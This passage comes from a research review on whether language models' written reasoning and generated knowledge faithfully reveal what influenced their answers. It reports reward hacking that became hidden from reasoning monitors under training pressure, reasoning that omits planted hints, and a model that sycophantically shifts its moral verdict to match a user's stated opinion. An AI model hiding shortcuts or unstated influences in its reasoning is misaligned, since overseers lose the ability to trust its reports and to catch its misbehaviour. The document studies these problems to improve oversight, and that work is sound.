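A reply can depend both on the generated knowledge and on things the model never writes down. Suppose the man who needs flowers mentions that he has always liked roses himself. The model writes "rose is a type of flower" and suggests roses, mainly because he said he liked them. The written statement is true and relevant, and the reply uses it, but the statement omits the main influence on the reply.

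TBS cannot state an influence such as "this speaker wants to hear about roses," because the knowledge it was trained to produce consists of ConceptNet facts put into sentences. Current reasoning models can write such a statement in their thinking drafts, so the question for them is whether they mention the influences that matter.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers plant an influence themselves. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, credit Turpin and colleagues with drawing wide attention to the problem of unfaithful reasoning in 2023. The 2023 study showed that models interpreted the evidence in a prompt selectively, to reach conclusions that seemed fixed in advance. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models hints and found that the written reasoning often omitted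 the hint that led to the answer.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, adapted that design. They ask a model a question and then ask it again with the added line "An authoritative professor indicates the answer is", followed by the correct answer. They keep only the questions that the model got wrong without the hint and right with it, and calculate

φ = share of these cases where the model explicitly mentions the hint

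The ordinary reasoning models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mentioned the hint in 48% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The average of the twelve results is 70%, so in about three cases in ten the hint apparently changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it. Some of these cases probably weren't caused by the hint, because a model that samples its answers can fail a question once and get it right the next time without help.

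Training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised the model's written reasoning for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly.

According to a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

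If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The penalty would then have done little to stop the hacking that the model wrote about openly. In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible in this way, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change.

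People reading this model's reasoning late in the run would have found less and less to worry about. They could not have told from the text alone that the reasoning had become less reliable as evidence of what the model was doing.

Some influences never appear in the text, because a model also computes a great deal between tokens. Ouro, a family of models that Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, does more of this computation by running the same layers several times for each token, so that much of the reasoning takes place in hidden numerical states. Zhu and colleagues report that these states agree better with the final outputs than written reasoning does. However, people can't read them as they can read the knowledge in TBS, an advantage that Zhou and colleagues noted.

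### Readers see only the text

The annotators in the TBS study saw a conversation, a statement of knowledge and a reply. If Models A and B produced the same statement and reply for the same conversation, any careful reader would have to judge them the same way. A judgment that the reply uses the knowledge can therefore show that the knowledge is a plausible explanation of the reply, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but not whether it is a faithful one.

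FaithCoT-Bench is the most direct test of whether experts could do better if they looked specifically for unfaithful reasoning. Shen and colleagues collected 1,183 pieces of written reasoning from four models on questions about logic, facts, mathematics and biology. Two experts labelled each piece as faithful or unfaithful and marked the steps responsible. They discussed their disagreements and discarded any they couldn't resolve. Their final kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 therefore partly reflects the discussion and is weaker evidence of how often two experts would agree independently.

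Shen and colleagues labelled about a third of the reasoning unfaithful, relying only on signs in the text. The most common sign was skipped steps, followed by selective use of the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, and they treat these signs as a practical substitute for observing it.

The experts also called pieces unfaithful more often when the answer was wrong (204 of 393, or 52%) than when it was correct (185 of 790, or 23%). Models may really be less faithful when a question is too hard for them. But a bad argument for a wrong answer also looks more suspicious than a good argument for a correct one, even if both accurately represent what the model did.

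Shen and colleagues then tested eleven automatic methods against the experts' labels. Language models acting as judges generally did best. The better judge's F1 ranged from 79.2 on Llama 3.1's biology reasoning to 41.6 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's mathematics reasoning. Both scores were well above the 43.8 and 13.6 that random labels would have scored on the same sets.

Judges had more trouble detecting unfaithful reasoning in the stronger models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge of whole arguments scored 76.1 on Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning and 50.9 on Gemini's. Random labels scored 34.8 on both, so the difference isn't just due to one model having fewer unfaithful cases to find. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing explanations, which would make unfaithful reasoning harder to catch by reading it.

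We should be cautious about the ranking of the methods, however, because the experts labelled the reasoning by reading it, which favours methods that also rely on reading it. Other methods alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. When their results differ from the experts' labels, they are scored as errors, though they might have detected something about the model that the text didn't show. For Gemini's biology answers, removing steps scored 66.7 and the better judge only 42.5.

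Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*. Reasoning has *causal* faithfulness if it reflects the computations that caused the answer, and *observable* faithfulness if it is logical, draws on the evidence and agrees with the answer. FaithCoT-Bench's labels mostly concern observable faithfulness, and so does a judgment that a dialogue reply uses the generated knowledge.

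Lv and colleagues also tried to detect poor reasoning using a model's hidden states and its uncertainty about the answer after each step. They measured detection by the chance that a good piece of reasoning ranks above a bad one, so guessing scores 0.5. The score was 0.79 to 0.90 for mathematical reasoning with labelled errors, depending on the problems and the scoring model. On FaithCoT-Bench, it was only 0.54 to 0.60 for the logic questions and 0.66 to 0.80 for the factual ones. These signals are evidently better at finding mistakes than at finding reasoning the experts called unfaithful.

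### Testing systems with separate parts

Researchers can more easily trace what influences a reply in a dialogue system with a separate knowledge step than in a model that writes a long thinking draft. When K2R runs as two networks, the knowledge network can affect the reply only through a short text, which researchers can read and replace.

The one-model version of TBS shares some of this advantage. This type of language model calculates each new token from the tokens before it, and any internal values kept from the knowledge step depend only on those same tokens. If researchers replace the knowledge statement and run the model again, nothing of the old statement remains. But the knowledge and the reply are not independent, because the same parameters write both, so the knowledge can more easily be a preview of a reply that was coming anyway.

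A test of TBS also has to account for knowledge from earlier turns, because the model's input can contain the knowledge generated for each previous turn along with the dialogue. If an earlier knowledge statement was about roses, replacing only the latest one with a statement about tulips would leave the word "rose" in the input. A reply about roses could then still depend on generated knowledge, and the test would not detect this.

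If separate networks generate the knowledge and the reply, researchers could remove the man's request from the reply network's input, keep the statement about roses, and see whether the reply still mentions roses. The conversation could then no longer be a common cause of the statement and the reply, but the reply network's input would be unusual and raise the same difficulties as other unfamiliar text.

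These tests can establish quite firmly that a reply depends on the generated knowledge, but they treat each network as a closed box. They can show that the sentence about Starbucks changed K2R's reply without showing why the network used that sentence instead of ignoring it. The claim that written knowledge explains the reply is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that it explains the model's inner workings.

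### How partial explanations can help

An explanation can be useful even if it leaves out some of what shaped the reply. TBS's question to the hunter about changing his mind seems baffling by itself, but the statement it generated beforehand, "move is related to change", suggests where the mistake came from. A developer could check this by replacing the statement, then look for similar bad links.

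One way to measure how much a reader learns from an explanation is to test whether it helps predict what the model will do in a slightly different situation. Hase and Potts gave a second language model, the *simulator*, a question and the first model's answer, and had it predict the first model's answer to a related question, which might ask for the least of something instead of the most. The simulator did this once with the first model's reasoning and once without it.

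Reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, raised the simulator's accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on two of the datasets. This benefit is small, but the test was hard because Hase and Potts had chosen questions where the two models disagreed about the right answer. The simulator therefore couldn't predict the other model's answer just by answering the question itself.

The same approach would suit dialogue. Researchers could show readers the request for flowers with TBS's statement and its reply, then ask what TBS would say if the man added that his wife can't stand roses. Other readers would answer the same question without seeing the statement. If seeing the statement didn't improve the predictions, it would be hard to see what the statement explained, even if people often judged that the reply used it.

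### Training models to disclose what influences them

Written reasoning can become more informative if training rewards it for that. Hase and Potts's method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, turns the prediction test into a training signal. In its main version, a question with two possible answers includes a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of them. The model reasons and answers. The simulator reads all of this and predicts what the model would answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if

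simulator's prediction = the model's actual answer without the cue

If the simulator's prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state that the cue influenced it, with up to ten attempts to produce a version that lets the simulator predict correctly. Training then makes the successful versions more probable and the misleading ones less probable, but it doesn't discourage the model from following the cue.

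In one example, a woman ate the last donut although her husband had said he was saving it. She asks whether this was morally unacceptable and adds that she thinks it wasn't. The model answers no, but it answers yes when her opinion is left out. Before training, it reasons that eating the donut was minor and probably acceptable. After training, it first reasons that the act was inconsiderate, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still answers no, so a reader can see that her opinion changed the answer.

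(Hase and Potts write that the earlier reasoning doesn't mention her opinion. The version they print does note it, but without any sign that it affected the answer.)

Before training, the simulator recognised 12% of the cases where a cue had changed the answer to a set of logic questions, compared with 87% afterwards. It wrongly reported an influence less than 3% of the time. Predictions made without the reasoning hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning. Asking for faithful reasoning in the prompt helped much less than training, and telling gpt-oss-120b to think harder made almost no difference.

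The improvement didn't extend to everything. Some cues argue against an answer, for instance with a fake code comment that marks it as incorrect. Hase and Potts scored the predictions with

G-mean = √(share of real influences recognised × share of unaffected answers recognised)

For Qwen3-235B, this rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. With the more general question pairs, the benefit of reading gpt-oss-120b's reasoning rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one dataset and 3 on another. Training on cues didn't help with the general pairs, and training on the general pairs didn't help with cues. The models apparently learned to disclose certain kinds of influence, which is useful but much less than learning to describe their own reasoning.

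ReFIne trains models to write in fixed sections. The model restates the problem, lists the facts it will rely on and makes a plan, then reasons, answers and assesses its confidence. Sun and colleagues compared these models with others that had the same amount of training on ordinary reasoning. When a hint had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the ReFIne models mentioned the hint in 89% of cases on average, compared with 70% for the others.

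ReFIne suggests that its models mention hints more often partly because the list of facts encourages them to include everything they were given. Its figures support this. The ReFIne models mentioned the hint about 1.27 times as often as the other models when it had changed the answer, and 1.28 times as often across all the problems, so they seem to mention hints more in general, not just when a hint matters. Counterfactual Simulation Training also penalises reasoning that attributes an answer to a cue that didn't affect it, which makes a mention stronger evidence that the cue affected the answer.

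Part of ReFIne's training reward depends on whether the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" occur in the model's reasoning, and each word counts for a third of that part. For the smallest model on competition mathematics, this stage of training raised explicit references to the restated problem from 7% to 94%. A judge found that the reasoning followed the restated problem 98% of the time both before and after this stage. The model referred to the restated problem far more often without following it any more closely, which is a good reason not to treat such references as evidence of use.

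Google's training run and these two methods all influence what a model writes, but in different ways. The penalty gave the model an incentive not to mention a shortcut, while Counterfactual Simulation Training rewards a model for stating an influence that changed its answer. A comparable reward for TBS would depend on whether the stated knowledge helps someone predict how the reply changes with the conversation. TBS was trained only to match the target knowledge and the target reply.

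### What each check establishes

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge comes first and is part of the input | The reply could depend on it | Whether the reply does depend on it |
| Presence or word overlap | The two texts share words | Whether the words came from the conversation |
| Judged use | Readers see a connection between the knowledge and the reply | Whether the model would have replied in the same way without the knowledge |
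| Support | The reply follows from the knowledge and the history | Whether the model relied on the knowledge |
| Comparison with replies written without knowledge | The minimum share of replies that the knowledge changed | How many replies took their content from the knowledge but would have been the same anyway |
| Replacement, with quality measured | The knowledge affects how good the replies are | Whether the replies follow its content |
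| Replacement, with content measured | The replies can take specific content from the knowledge | What else influenced them, and how the model used the text |
| Broken logic with the same words | Whether the stated relation affects the reply's probability | Whether the facts in the knowledge affect the reply |
| A changed conclusion in a thinking draft | Whether the answer follows the new conclusion | Whether the answer depends on the rest of the draft |
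| Planted hints | Whether the reasoning mentions one known influence | Whether it omits influences that nobody planted |
| Expert or model judges of faithfulness | Whether the text shows visible signs of poor reasoning | Whether it matches the process inside the model |
| Prediction of behaviour in changed situations | Whether the text helps readers anticipate the model | Whether it would help with other kinds of change |
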